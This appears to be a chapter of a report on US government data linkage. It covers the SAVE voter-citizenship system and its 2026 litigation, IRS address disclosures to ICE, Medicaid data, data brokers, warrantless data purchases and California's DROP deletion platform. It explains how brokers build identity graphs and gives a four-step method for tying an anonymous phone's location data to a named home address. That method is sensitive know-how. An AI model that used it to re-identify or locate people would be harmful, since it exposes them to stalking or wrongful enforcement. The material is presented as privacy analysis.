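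Executive Order 14248, a 25 March order on elections, required DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to make its databases available to election officials. It also required DHS to work with the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting team, to compare voter records with immigration databases.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and both orders told agencies to act within the law. But they still changed what officials did by shifting the default from withholding files to sharing them, so an agency now needed a reason to refuse.

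DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on 15 May 2025 and launched the new SAVE a week later, before either had published a Privacy Act notice. DHS issued its notice on 31 October, after being sued, declaring its changes effective that day and inviting comments afterwards. By then, states had been using the system to check voters for five months. The Social Security Administration published its own notice on 12 November.

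### The ruling of 22 June 2026

The League of Women Voters, three of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2025. The League of Women Voters (2026) objected in its amended complaint that the government could now search millions of Americans' sensitive data in a single query. Judge Sooknanan ruled for the challengers on 22 June 2026 and set aside the new system nationwide.

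The judge found that the Social Security Act made the numbers and related records confidential. The government barely contested this point before her ruling. Afterward, it made a serious textual argument that the provision covers only records obtained or maintained under laws passed since October 1990, whereas Social Security numbers date from 1936.

The dispute about routine uses has wider consequences for record linkage. Sooknanan held that the Social Security Administration collected the information to establish who could work and claim benefits, a purpose unrelated to checking voters. Sauer replied that the purpose of a Social Security number is to identify people, and that SAVE uses it for that purpose. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later dissented in the appeals court, agreed that Sooknanan had defined the purpose too narrowly for what he called a "nearly universal identifier".

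The government's argument works better for the Social Security number than for the rest of the file. SAVE uses the number to find Ines, but she can lose her vote because of the citizenship code, which the agency collected to run Social Security. If identifying someone were enough to make a disclosure compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, nearly any two files containing Social Security numbers could be joined, and purpose limitation would be weakest for the records that are easiest to link.

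Sooknanan also ruled that the government must give notice and take comments before putting records to a new use, which it had clearly failed to do. Sauer answered that the agencies had since published notices and considered the comments, so a past failure could not justify stopping the system in future. Katsas accepted this too. If they are right, an agency can start sharing records and do the notice and comment afterward, so it has little reason to wait the 30 days.

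Sauer and Sooknanan also disagreed over who can enforce the Privacy Act. For most violations, the act itself lets individuals sue only for damages, and only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. Sauer argued that organisations could not avoid this limit by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. Sooknanan allowed such a claim, relying on earlier decisions that had used the general law to provide remedies missing from the Privacy Act. On the government's reading, Ines could seek compensation after an unlawful disclosure but could not ask a court to prevent another.

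### Conflicting orders, then a stay

DHS switched off the new features and appealed. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal. The majority declined to excuse the government for raising its Social Security Act arguments late, and was not persuaded by them anyway. It did not rule on the Privacy Act.

Meanwhile, a federal court in Florida had issued a conflicting order. Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio had complained that the old SAVE could not answer most of their queries. In November 2025 DHS settled with them and promised searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. On 7 July 2026 the Florida court ordered DHS to keep that promise. DHS restored some of these features for those four states only, an arrangement that lasted 11 weeks.

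The government then went to the Supreme Court, which suspended Sooknanan's ruling by six votes to three on 25 September in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). In an unsigned opinion, the majority first rejected the government's claim that nobody had a right to sue. One of the League's members, a naturalised citizen in Louisiana, had an outdated Social Security record and would probably have had to prove her citizenship. The Court counted that burden as an injury.

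In assessing whether SAVE was legal, the majority relied on section 1373 of a 1996 immigration law. Under that section, "notwithstanding" any other law, no government body or official may restrict another from exchanging citizenship or immigration information with DHS. DHS must also answer when a state asks about a person's status. The majority reasoned that a ban on obstructing an exchange must also authorise it, because otherwise an official would break either section 1373 by refusing to share the information or the privacy laws by sharing it. It therefore thought that section 1373 probably overrides both the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act.

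Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, disagreed, arguing that the section forbids officials and agencies to impose restrictions, but here the restriction comes from laws Congress passed. The majority called this distinction illusory, because a law restricts information only when someone invokes it.

Sooknanan had already given two reasons to doubt the government's reading. First, the same 1996 law created a trial scheme for checking workers, let the Social Security Administration confirm names and numbers for it, and tightly limited any further use. Congress would hardly have needed those provisions if section 1373 already gave access to the files. Second, Justice Department lawyers advised in 1999 that section 1373 did not clearly authorise officials to disclose information that another federal law protected, in that case census records.

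The government's best reply was that, in practice, DHS needs Social Security data to comply with Section 1373. The section tells DHS to verify the status of "any individual" a state asks about, and immigration files contain little about people born in the United States. Sauer complained that neither lower court had explained how DHS could do this without Social Security data. The word "notwithstanding" also helps the government, since Congress uses it to settle conflicts with other laws. The text can support either reading, though the majority's gives a ban on obstruction a very broad effect.

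The justices also disagreed about whom a delay would harm. The majority said Sooknanan's order kept the government from using the system it thought best for answering states. Stella's *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* reports that Jackson compared the majority's reasoning to a seesaw with weight on only one side. She thought the harm of burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to a government that probably lacked the authority it claimed.

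Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, so the ruling came too late for lawful mass removals before the November midterms. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* (2026) quotes Jackson as expecting only individual checks before the vote. Knutson's *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had argued that states could still remove individual voters whom the federal government flagged. If a state can upload its whole roll and then treat each result as an individual case, the 90-day rule offers much less protection. For most states, the 90-day period ended with the election on 3 November.

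The stay rests on a prediction about who will win, and it lasts until the appeals end. The Supreme Court's docket listed no further step by late November. States can again search by Social Security number and upload whole voter rolls until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal.

### The Client Data System

SAVE needed an agreement between two agencies and a law that might override the Privacy Act. An agency that joins only its own files faces fewer obstacles. The Social Security Administration joined its own files in October 2026 with its Client Data System.

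The Privacy Act lets an agency's employees use its records when their work requires it, without the consent of the people concerned. The 1988 act exempts most comparisons an agency makes among its own files. These exemptions make sense because a clerk handling Marian's retirement claim needs her earnings history, and correcting an error once is better than correcting it in several places.

But joining the files also increases what a later disclosure can reveal. Twenty-three attorneys general objected to the system's routine uses, the part of a Privacy Act notice that determines who outside the agency may receive records. If a routine use is worded broadly, an outside agency could obtain in one request much more than it would learn from any one of the separate files.

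Under Sooknanan's reading, each disclosure would still have to be compatible with the agency's reason for collecting that information. A Social Security agency may hold earnings to calculate pensions, medical evidence to decide disability claims, and citizenship codes to issue Social Security numbers. A use compatible with one of these purposes may be incompatible with the others, so a single routine use for the joined record would be hard to justify.

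The Supreme Court's stay does not settle that question. It relied on a law about citizenship and immigration information exchanged with DHS, which would not by itself let the Social Security Administration send Marian's medical evidence to another department. Under the government's broader argument about routine uses, identifying people is a compatible purpose in itself. If a court accepted that, the agency could much more easily defend disclosures from the joined file.

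## The IRS and ICE: matching 1.28 million names to tax addresses

Under the Privacy Act, an agency can often share its records with another agency by publishing a routine use. It can't do this with tax records, which section 6103 of the US tax code keeps confidential unless the code provides an exception. One exception lets criminal investigators ask about a taxpayer if they already have that person's name and address. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relied on this exception to send 47,289 home addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. For nine in ten of these addresses, the IRS had not checked whether ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address.

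### An address in exchange for an address

Congress rewrote section 6103 in 1976, after Watergate revealed that the White House had used tax records to harass its enemies. The section protects nearly everything the IRS holds about a person, including their name, mailing address and taxpayer number. That number is a Social Security number or, for people who don't have one, an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which many immigrants without legal status use to pay tax.

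In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, Judge Indira Talwani (2026) describes three exceptions for crimes unrelated to tax.

| Exception | What investigators can get | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| 6103(i)(1) | Anything the taxpayer filed | A court order, based on reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime |
| 6103(i)(2) | Information from other sources, such as papers seized in a police raid | A written request from the head of the agency or another senior official |
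| 6103(i)(5) | Information for finding a fugitive | A court order and an arrest warrant for a federal felony |

ICE used the second exception, which doesn't involve a judge. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law at issue and the specific reason the information is relevant. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information, and they may use it only for that investigation.

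The address requirement limits record linkage. An investigator must already know where Marian Holt lives to ask the IRS about her, so they can't use the tax file to find her home from her name alone. The IRS manual used to tell staff to refuse requests that sought only an address, because the requester was supposed to have one already. The IRS removed that instruction on 17 April 2025, ten days after it signed a data-sharing agreement with ICE.

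If the IRS may release addresses at all, even a strict address requirement doesn't stop an agency from using someone's old address to get their new one.

### Three requests in June 2025

On 5 June ICE asked for the addresses of 7.6 million people, which it called "the full alien population". It admitted that it did not always have an address to supply, and said its main goal was to add the most recent address the IRS could find. The address requirement rules out this kind of search, and the IRS refused. The IRS also found a second request, for 7.3 million people, deficient, partly because ICE had not named the investigators or given specific reasons.

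The third request, on 27 June, covered about 1.28 million people whom immigration authorities had ordered to leave the country. Wilfully staying more than 90 days after such an order is a crime, so ICE could say it was investigating them. The IRS accepted this request.

TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes how the IRS conducted the search. A script first rejected any record whose address field was empty or lacked a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code. The IRS also limited the search to people who had overstayed a removal order by more than 90 days. The script then matched the remaining records in one of two ways, depending on whether ICE had supplied a taxpayer number.

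| | With a taxpayer number | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| What had to match the tax file | First name, last name and number | First name, last name and address |
| Further check on ICE's address | None | Exact match with an address in the tax file |
| Addresses disclosed | 42,695 (90.3%) | 4,594 (9.7%) |

The IRS disclosed an address for 3.7 per cent of the records. TIGTA calculated that the 47,289 addresses belonged to about 46,965 people, so ICE had listed some people more than once.

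When a record included a taxpayer number, the script never compared ICE's address with anything. Entries such as "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED" followed by the non-existent ZIP code 99999 therefore passed, as did addresses that had no ZIP code but a five-digit street number.

This design was reasonable for record linkage alone. A name and a taxpayer number identify someone better than a name and an address do, so also checking the address would have added little accuracy and lost some true matches. But the law requires the address to make the agency show that it already knows whom it is asking about.

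The script was also too strict, which accidentally protected some people. It treated "AVE" and "AVE." as different addresses, and "JOHN DOE" and "JOHNMICHAEL DOE" as different people. A program like Splink would have found many of these matches, and the IRS would have disclosed more addresses. TIGTA did not count the missed matches. The 3.7 per cent figure does not measure recall, because many people on ICE's list may have left the country or never filed a tax return.

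ICE compared the results with its own list and identified about 33,000 "updated addresses". Roughly 70 per cent of the disclosures therefore gave ICE an address it did not have.

### Why the judge and the IRS counted differently

In November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington ordered the IRS to stop sharing addresses with ICE unless it strictly followed section 6103. In February 2026 the IRS admitted in a sworn statement that some of ICE's addresses had been incomplete, which it estimated affected less than 5 per cent of the disclosures, or fewer than 2,400. Two weeks later, Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times (Bramwell, 2026, *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*).

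The IRS counted only addresses that were visibly unusable, while Kollar-Kotelly counted every disclosure based on a taxpayer number, because the IRS had never confirmed that ICE's address was the taxpayer's. Her count fits the statute better, since an address can look complete and still belong to someone else. In most of her 42,695 cases, though, the name and number probably led to the right person.

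### What the courts have allowed

Kollar-Kotelly's order applied to the IRS but did not stop ICE from using the addresses it already had. On 5 February 2026, Judge Talwani in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department, DHS, from viewing, copying or acting on those addresses.

Talwani objected mainly to who had received the data. ICE had named one assistant director as the person engaged in all 1.28 million investigations. If each officer could work on 100 cases, ICE would have had to name 12,800 officers. The requirement that someone be working on each case therefore limits the size of a request, and better software can't remove that limit.

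The addresses had also passed through two technical units that were not investigating anyone, and were stored on one engineer's government computer. Talwani doubted that ICE could limit their use to criminal cases, since the same officers decide during an investigation whether to seek a prosecution or deport the person without one.

The government argues that the IRS had to disclose the addresses. Under a 1982 amendment, a taxpayer's identity does not count as information the taxpayer filed when the request is made in writing. Identity, as the tax code defines it, includes a mailing address. On the government's reading, no court order is therefore necessary, and the IRS "shall disclose" the address when it receives a valid request.

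Opponents reply that Congress only wanted to let the IRS attach a name and address to other information it was releasing, which is how the White House counsel explained the amendment in 1982. They can also point to the exception for fugitives, arguing that Congress would hardly have required a warrant and a court order if a letter were enough to get the same address.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's reading on 24 February 2026 in a separate case, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) quotes the court as calling the text "crystal clear". The wording favours the government, though this reading makes the exception for fugitives much less necessary. But the court considered only the written agreement, which required ICE to supply addresses and name its investigators.

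A different panel of the same court reviewed what the IRS had actually done and unanimously upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order on 8 September. Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes the panel's finding that the script accepted "any random five or nine digits" as an address. The panel also found that the IRS had failed to limit disclosure to people working on the investigations. In *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, Raymond (2026) reports Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without considering any of them individually.

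The government called the flawed disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*. This may explain why entries such as "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED" got through, but not the other disclosures based on taxpayer numbers, because the IRS had designed the script to release those addresses without comparing them.

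The two D.C. Circuit rulings are compatible. Together they suggest that an investigator working on one person's case may send the IRS that person's name and last known address and receive a newer address, but probably may not use a script to do this for a million people.

The government has also appealed against Talwani's order. The First Circuit heard the case on 7 October 2026, and Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the judges repeatedly suggested that accepting the government's argument could expose nearly anyone's tax returns. No ruling had been reported by early December, and both orders remain in force while the cases continue.

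The Supreme Court's September order in the SAVE case may give the government another argument. The majority thought section 1373 of the 1996 immigration law probably overrides other confidentiality rules. But section 1373 concerns information about citizenship and immigration status, so the government would have to persuade a court that this includes a home address.

Neither injunction prevents ICE from getting data elsewhere. TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026) quotes a Politico report that ICE agreed in June to buy ITINs from a private supplier for fraud investigations.

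Sharing tax records can also make them worse by discouraging people from filing. The IRS said in 1995 that ITINs were for tax use only, and community groups encouraged immigrants to file on that basis. Several groups told Talwani that their members were now afraid to file. Purpose limitation therefore helps the IRS as well as taxpayers, because the agency depends on people reporting their own income and addresses.

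### Could officers arrest the wrong person?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that linkage errors in bulk matching lead to enforcement against the wrong person. In *Linking Tax And ICE Data May Hurt Many US Citizens*, former IRS employee Barry Johnson explains how this could happen. He expected ICE to supply no shared identifier, so the IRS would have to match names and addresses by probability. He thought staff cuts would leave few people to clean the data or check doubtful matches. He warned that names alone would not be enough, since the IRS itself had employed at least two people named Barry Johnson.

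ICE supplied a taxpayer number for nine out of ten of the people the IRS found. A mistyped number might belong to a stranger, but the record would match only if the stranger also had the same first and last name. Using the illustrative chances given earlier for names, that would happen about once in 20,000 times. Even if all 1.28 million records had contained a stranger's number, only about 64 would have matched by coincidence. Identity theft is a more likely source of error. If someone had worked under a citizen's name and number and ICE had recorded both, the IRS could have given ICE the citizen's address.

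The 4,594 matches by name and address carry more risk of a false match. A father and son may share both. Talwani noted that nearly half of Korean Americans have one of three surnames, and that many immigrants live in shared homes or the same apartment complexes. TIGTA gave no false-match rate for either method, so nobody outside the agencies knows how many addresses belonged to the wrong person.

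A correct match could also send officers to the wrong home, because the IRS supplied each person's last known address and another family may have moved in since. Some people with removal orders have temporary official permission to stay. They may have received a Social Security number because of it, which would have made them easier to match. Talwani also understood ICE to have compared the IRS addresses with its own records for people with "the same or similar names". If so, ICE's comparison was much looser than the IRS's.

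The government told the First Circuit that these fears were "speculative theories", Shaw reports in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*. Talwani cited the arrest of a citizen in Minnesota as an example of misidentification, but did not connect it to tax data. The lack of a known case involving tax data is weak evidence that the data are safe to use, since ICE said that only one engineer had access to them before Talwani barred their use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument therefore applies better to what ICE might have done with the addresses than to most of the IRS's matching. Johnson recommended that ICE check each address against another source before acting on it, and let people challenge errors.

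### Medicaid addresses

ICE has had more success getting addresses from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Data-Sharing for Immigration Enforcement*, published by Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents the challengers in the Washington tax case, reports that ICE gained access in summer 2025 to data on 79 million enrollees, including ethnicity and home addresses. Some enrollees are immigrants without legal status, because states must offer emergency Medicaid regardless of status. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco blocked the sharing for the 20 states that had sued, because the agencies had not properly explained their change of policy. That December he allowed ICE to receive basic details, including addresses, of people in the country unlawfully, but not their health records or data on citizens and lawful permanent residents.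 No Medicaid rule requires ICE to supply an address first, as section 6103 does for tax data, and a general immigration law entitles DHS to information about the identity and location of foreigners. ICE can therefore obtain home addresses in bulk from Medicaid that it cannot obtain in bulk from tax records.

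## Data brokers: commercial records bought, joined and searched

ICE can also buy home addresses from data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. California's register listed more than 650 of them in October 2026. Section 6103 requires investigators to supply a taxpayer's address and name the officers working on the case, but a broker can sell Marian Holt's address without asking for either piece of information.

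### How a broker builds a profile

Brokers combine sources that identify people in different ways.

| Source | What it adds | Identifiers it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Property, voting, court cases | Name, address, birth date |
| Credit header (the personal details at the top of a credit report) | Past addresses | Name, address, birth date, Social Security number, phone number |
| Loyalty scheme | Purchases | Name, phone number, email address |
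| Phone apps | Apps used, places visited | Advertising identifier, sometimes an email address |
| Vehicle data | Car owned, sometimes its movements | Vehicle identification number |

An advertising identifier is a code that a phone gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device. California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, says in its *DROP FAQ* (2026) that a name alone may not be enough to find someone in a broker's files, so brokers commonly use phone numbers and email addresses. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) lists reproductive health, immigration status, sexual orientation and union membership among the data that brokers may hold.

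A broker joins these sources by building an identity graph, a record of which identifiers belong together. Some of the evidence for these links is strong. If Marian logs in to a shopping app with her email address, the app can connect that address to her phone's advertising identifier. Other evidence is weaker, such as two devices using the same home internet connection every evening.

Four links connect Marian's 2011 court record to her phone. The court record matches the voter list on birth date and a similar name, and the voter list matches the credit header on name and address. The credit header includes her mobile number, which is also in her loyalty account. The email address in that account leads to her phone's advertising identifier. If each link is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right about 81 per cent of the time. Her forum account stays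 separate unless she registered with the same email address and the forum shared it.

Brokers that serve advertisers can accept weaker links between records than a court or police force should, because showing an advert to the wrong person does little harm.

In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought data on US military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. The $4 that Wan and colleagues assumed it costs to look up one person is therefore far too high for a bulk buyer.

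### From an advertising identifier to a home address

Location data sold with an advertising identifier has no name attached. Suppose a buyer has one month of data from a single phone. The buyer can probably find its owner in four steps:

1. Keep only the locations recorded between midnight and 5 a.m.
2. Group the points that are close together. On 26 of 30 nights, the phone was at the same place in a residential street.
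3. Find the address on a property map and look it up in the voter list. Two voters live there, Marian and a lodger.
4. Check where the phone goes on weekdays. It goes to the hospital where Marian works, so it is probably hers.

Someone could work out where one phone's owner lives from its location records with a spreadsheet and no AI. A single location accurate to 20 metres covers about 1,250 square metres, enough for two or three suburban houses, but a month of overnight locations usually shows which house is the owner's.

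The method works less well in a block of flats. If 150 adults live in Marian's building and one in 100 adults in her town works at the hospital, she probably has one or two neighbours who work there too. The method can also go badly wrong for people with unusual hours. If Marian's colleague Ines worked nights, it would identify the hospital as her home.

Marian can reset her advertising identifier or turn it off, and some phones disable this kind of tracking automatically. Resetting it gives her little protection if she keeps sharing her location. Four places and times are usually enough to single out one phone, so a new identifier that appears at her house at night and at the hospital during the day is easy to connect to the old one.

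### What immigration enforcement buys

The Migration Policy Institute's *Seeking to Ramp Up Deportations* (2025) describes ICE as probably one of the government's largest buyers of commercial credit, utility and motor-vehicle records. It cites an estimate that ICE could use these and other sources to find the addresses of three in four American adults in 2022. ICE spent $2.8 billion on data collection, data sharing and surveillance between 2008 and 2021, according to Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology. That is about $200 million a year, though it covers much more than purchases from brokers.

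The news organisation The Lever found that a clearing house owned by nine large airlines sold passenger names, itineraries and financial information for use by ICE and other agencies. State and local police reportedly searched a private network of number-plate cameras more than 4,000 times in about a year on behalf of federal immigration authorities.

Federal agencies can get around limits that states place on sharing data by buying the records from companies. Illinois, for example, requires a judicial warrant, subpoena or court order before it gives ICE driving-licence information, but this rule applies to the state's own officials. The Migration Policy Institute points out that if a state agency sells records to a company, the company may sell them on to ICE.

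Government agencies have bought phone location data too. Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* names DHS, Customs and Border Protection, the Secret Service and the IRS among the buyers. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had bought such data without first completing the required privacy assessments.

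Even a completed assessment may reveal little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII*, from December 2024, complained that no explicit guidance covered federal use of third-party data, and recommended that agencies disclose the vendor, source and licence terms of the personal data they buy. Without those details, someone whom ICE visits at an old address cannot know which company supplied the address.

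### What Palantir's software does, and where AI comes in

In April 2025 ICE expanded its contract with Palantir to build the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. The work was initially worth $30 million. According to federal contract records described by the Migration Policy Institute, the system was meant to identify people ICE could deport, track in near real time who was leaving the country voluntarily, and organise detention and removal.

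The contract records explicitly mention AI for the first purpose. ICE wanted it to search immigration records, criminal histories and information about membership of international criminal groups. The records are good evidence of what ICE ordered in 2025, but weak evidence of how the finished system works or how often it is right. They also don't show that AI decides which records belong to the same person. Many immigration files already contain an alien registration number, which software can use to join them without a language model.

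Two other uses of AI are better documented. ICE has used facial recognition to search driving-licence photographs in several states. DHS's published list of its AI uses for 2025 includes a Palantir tool that uses language models to summarise and translate tips from the public. Neither is evidence that language models join commercial records to government files. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI can re-identify people in commercial data. This is plausible, given the experiments on online accounts, but the Federation names no agency that has used AI for this.

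Mistakes in the underlying files may matter more than the choice of software. Between 2002 and 2004, police searches of an FBI database returned apparent immigration violations, but DHS could not confirm 42 per cent of them. The figure is old and may include outdated records as well as false matches. Software that added a recent home address to an unconfirmed record would make an arrest easier without making the alleged violation more likely to be true.

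### Why a purchase may need no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant to obtain private information as evidence of a crime. For decades, courts made an exception, known as the third-party doctrine, for information that people had given to a company, such as a bank.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, to seven days of location records from a mobile-phone company. The Court relied partly on Justice Alito's point in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the cost of following someone for a long time had limited how often police did it. Phone records let police cheaply reconstruct anyone's past movements, even if nobody suspected the person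 at the time. The Court did not decide whether police needed a warrant for records covering less than seven days.

The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google gave them 19 location histories, which they narrowed to nine and then three before learning any names. Justice Elena Kagan held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had been good enough.

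Google's data in *Chatrie* recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres, while the older records in *Carpenter* gave 101 locations a day, in areas of up to four square miles. In both cases, the government forced companies to hand over the records. The law firm ZwillGen reads *Chatrie*'s clear holding as covering only this kind of compulsion.

Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that some government bodies had concluded that the Fourth Amendment applies to purchases of data, but that most treated buying as a valid way around it. The best argument for buying is that the seller gives up the data voluntarily, so the government uses no power that an ordinary customer lacks.

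This argument assumes that the seller is entitled to give up the person's privacy. Police can't search a tenant's flat just because they have paid the landlord. In *Chatrie*, Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with companies merely by using their phones, so companies may not treat it as something to be "freely passed on to the government". *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) concludes that whether the government paid should make no difference. It also reports ICE's argument that data tied to advertising identifiers, unlike data tied to phone numbers, raise no Fourth Amendment problem. *Chatrie* weakens that argument too, because the location histories police first received had no names either.

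Still, the opinion can support either side. In one passage, police invade someone's privacy when they "demand" location data, which doesn't include buying it. In another, they do so when they "acquire" the data, which plainly does.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for a different reason, might also see a purchase differently. He treated the location history as Chatrie's property, partly because Google, in its terms, called it the user's information and promised to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Users have a weaker property claim when a weather app's terms allow it to sell their locations. Without Gorsuch's vote, all five justices in Kagan's majority would have to agree that her reasoning covers purchases.

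A court ruling on data purchases may take years, because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data and so can't challenge it. Brokers may also become more useful to police, because Google says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie* after moving its location histories onto users' devices in July 2025.

Congress could settle the matter sooner. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop certain technology companies from sharing customer records with government agencies. It passed the House but had not passed the Senate by December 2024, and Laperruque and Ringrose were still calling for it in July 2026. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require warrants for many purchases from brokers. Its supporters hoped to attach its reforms to the renewal of Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance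 for Sale* reports that Congress enacted none of these reforms before Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026.

### The exemption for public information

The exemption in Oregon's privacy law covers government records, widely distributed media and anything a company reasonably believes a person has lawfully made public. It applies to each piece of information separately, whereas the *Reporters Committee* ruling protected the compilation. A broker in Oregon can combine Marian's court record, voter registration and house purchase, and each remains exempt.

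Oregon's law is harder to apply to her forum posts, which she made public but not under the name Marian Holt. The law also covers "derived data", so a broker that used a language model to connect the posts to her name might have created new personal data. It is unclear from the statute whether the exemption for the posts would extend to that connection.

Some public records may need to stay available because journalists, employers and neighbours may have a legitimate interest in a conviction even after many years. Reynolds suggests ending the exemption for a record when the law seals or expunges the original. This would stop brokers from selling those records while preserving access to current ones.

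### California's single deletion request

Until 2026, a Californian who wanted brokers to delete their data had to contact each one. At ten minutes a request, writing to 650 brokers would take about 108 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* shows that people made little use of their rights in 2024.

The state's Delete Act replaced those requests with one form, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which takes less than ten minutes to complete. It opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* explains that brokers must check the platform at least every 45 days. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, they must also delete the data again if they reacquire it.

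DROP has to link records to delete them. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the system hashes each person's details, turning them into scrambled codes. Brokers hash their own records in the same way and look for identical codes. This usually hides people from brokers that don't already have records of them, but even a small difference in spelling prevents a match. "Marian Holt" and "Marion Holt" produce completely different codes, while an identity graph might easily connect them. Adding a phone number, email address or advertising identifier gives a broker more chances to find the right record.

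Hashing also hides less than it seems to, because there are fewer than ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and a broker that knows the hashing method could try them all. Legal limits on how brokers use the requests therefore still matter.

More than 550,000 people, about 1.4 per cent of Californians, had signed up for DROP by early October. In June, CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) had reported 300,000 sign-ups and 581 brokers on the register. Of the people who used DROP, 99 per cent had data deleted by at least one broker and 70 per cent by at least 100. A hundred brokers is only about 15 per cent of the register, but many of the others may have had no record of the person.

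Brokers can also refuse to delete exempt information, though they must report how many requests they refused and why. If Marian lived in California, a DROP request could remove her location history and purchases from a broker's files, but not the court record or the address from her voter registration. Information she gave directly to a company is also exempt, so the shop could keep her loyalty account.

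Safar reports in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* that only about 30 per cent of brokers had started processing requests by the regulator's August board meeting. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because their first 45 days had not yet passed.

The Delete Act allows fines of $200 a day for each request that a broker fails to process. A broker that ignored all 550,000 requests could in theory owe $110 million a day. Fines so far have been much smaller and have mostly been for failing to register. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists orders against six companies under the Delete Act between January and August 2026. One was SalesIntel, a Virginia broker that agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at $200. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st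 Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that the regulator also accused LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, of demanding unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

Brokers must also disclose in the register whether, in the past year, they have shared data with, or sold it to, the federal government, law enforcement or developers of generative AI. But CalPrivacy has found brokers giving incorrect information, so a broker's statement that it does not supply the government is useful only if somebody checks it.

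### Federal action against location brokers

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It sued the location broker Kochava in 2022. In January 2024 it announced a settlement barring another broker, X-Mode, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics. That December it announced a similar settlement with Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold location data to government contractors.

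These FTC orders can protect someone visiting a clinic from the companies they name, but other brokers can continue the same practices until the FTC acts against them too. The Gravy Analytics order also allows some sales for national security and law enforcement, so it restricts private buyers more than the government agencies whose purchases raise the constitutional question.

### Fraud checks and missing people

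Brokers argue that deleting or restricting their data would help criminals. A bank that receives a loan application can ask a broker whether the phone number and address on it have belonged to the named applicant for years. A thief who has stolen only that person's Social Security number will probably fail the check. Pension funds use brokers to find people who are owed money, and investigators use them to trace missing relatives, witnesses and debtors.

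These are real benefits, and the Delete Act partly protects them by exempting activities that federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws already cover. But the benefits don't justify every product that brokers sell. To check Marian's loan application, a bank needs a yes or no from a broker on whether her details match, not a record of her purchases or a month of her movements.

Tracing people is harder to make safe because the buyer wants the address itself. The same search could help a pension fund find a former employee or a violent man find the wife who left him. For pensions and inheritances, a broker could reduce this risk by passing on a message and letting the person decide whether to reply. That would work less well for debtors and reluctant witnesses, who may not want anyone to find them.

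## SyRI and hessenDATA: European courts on purpose limitation

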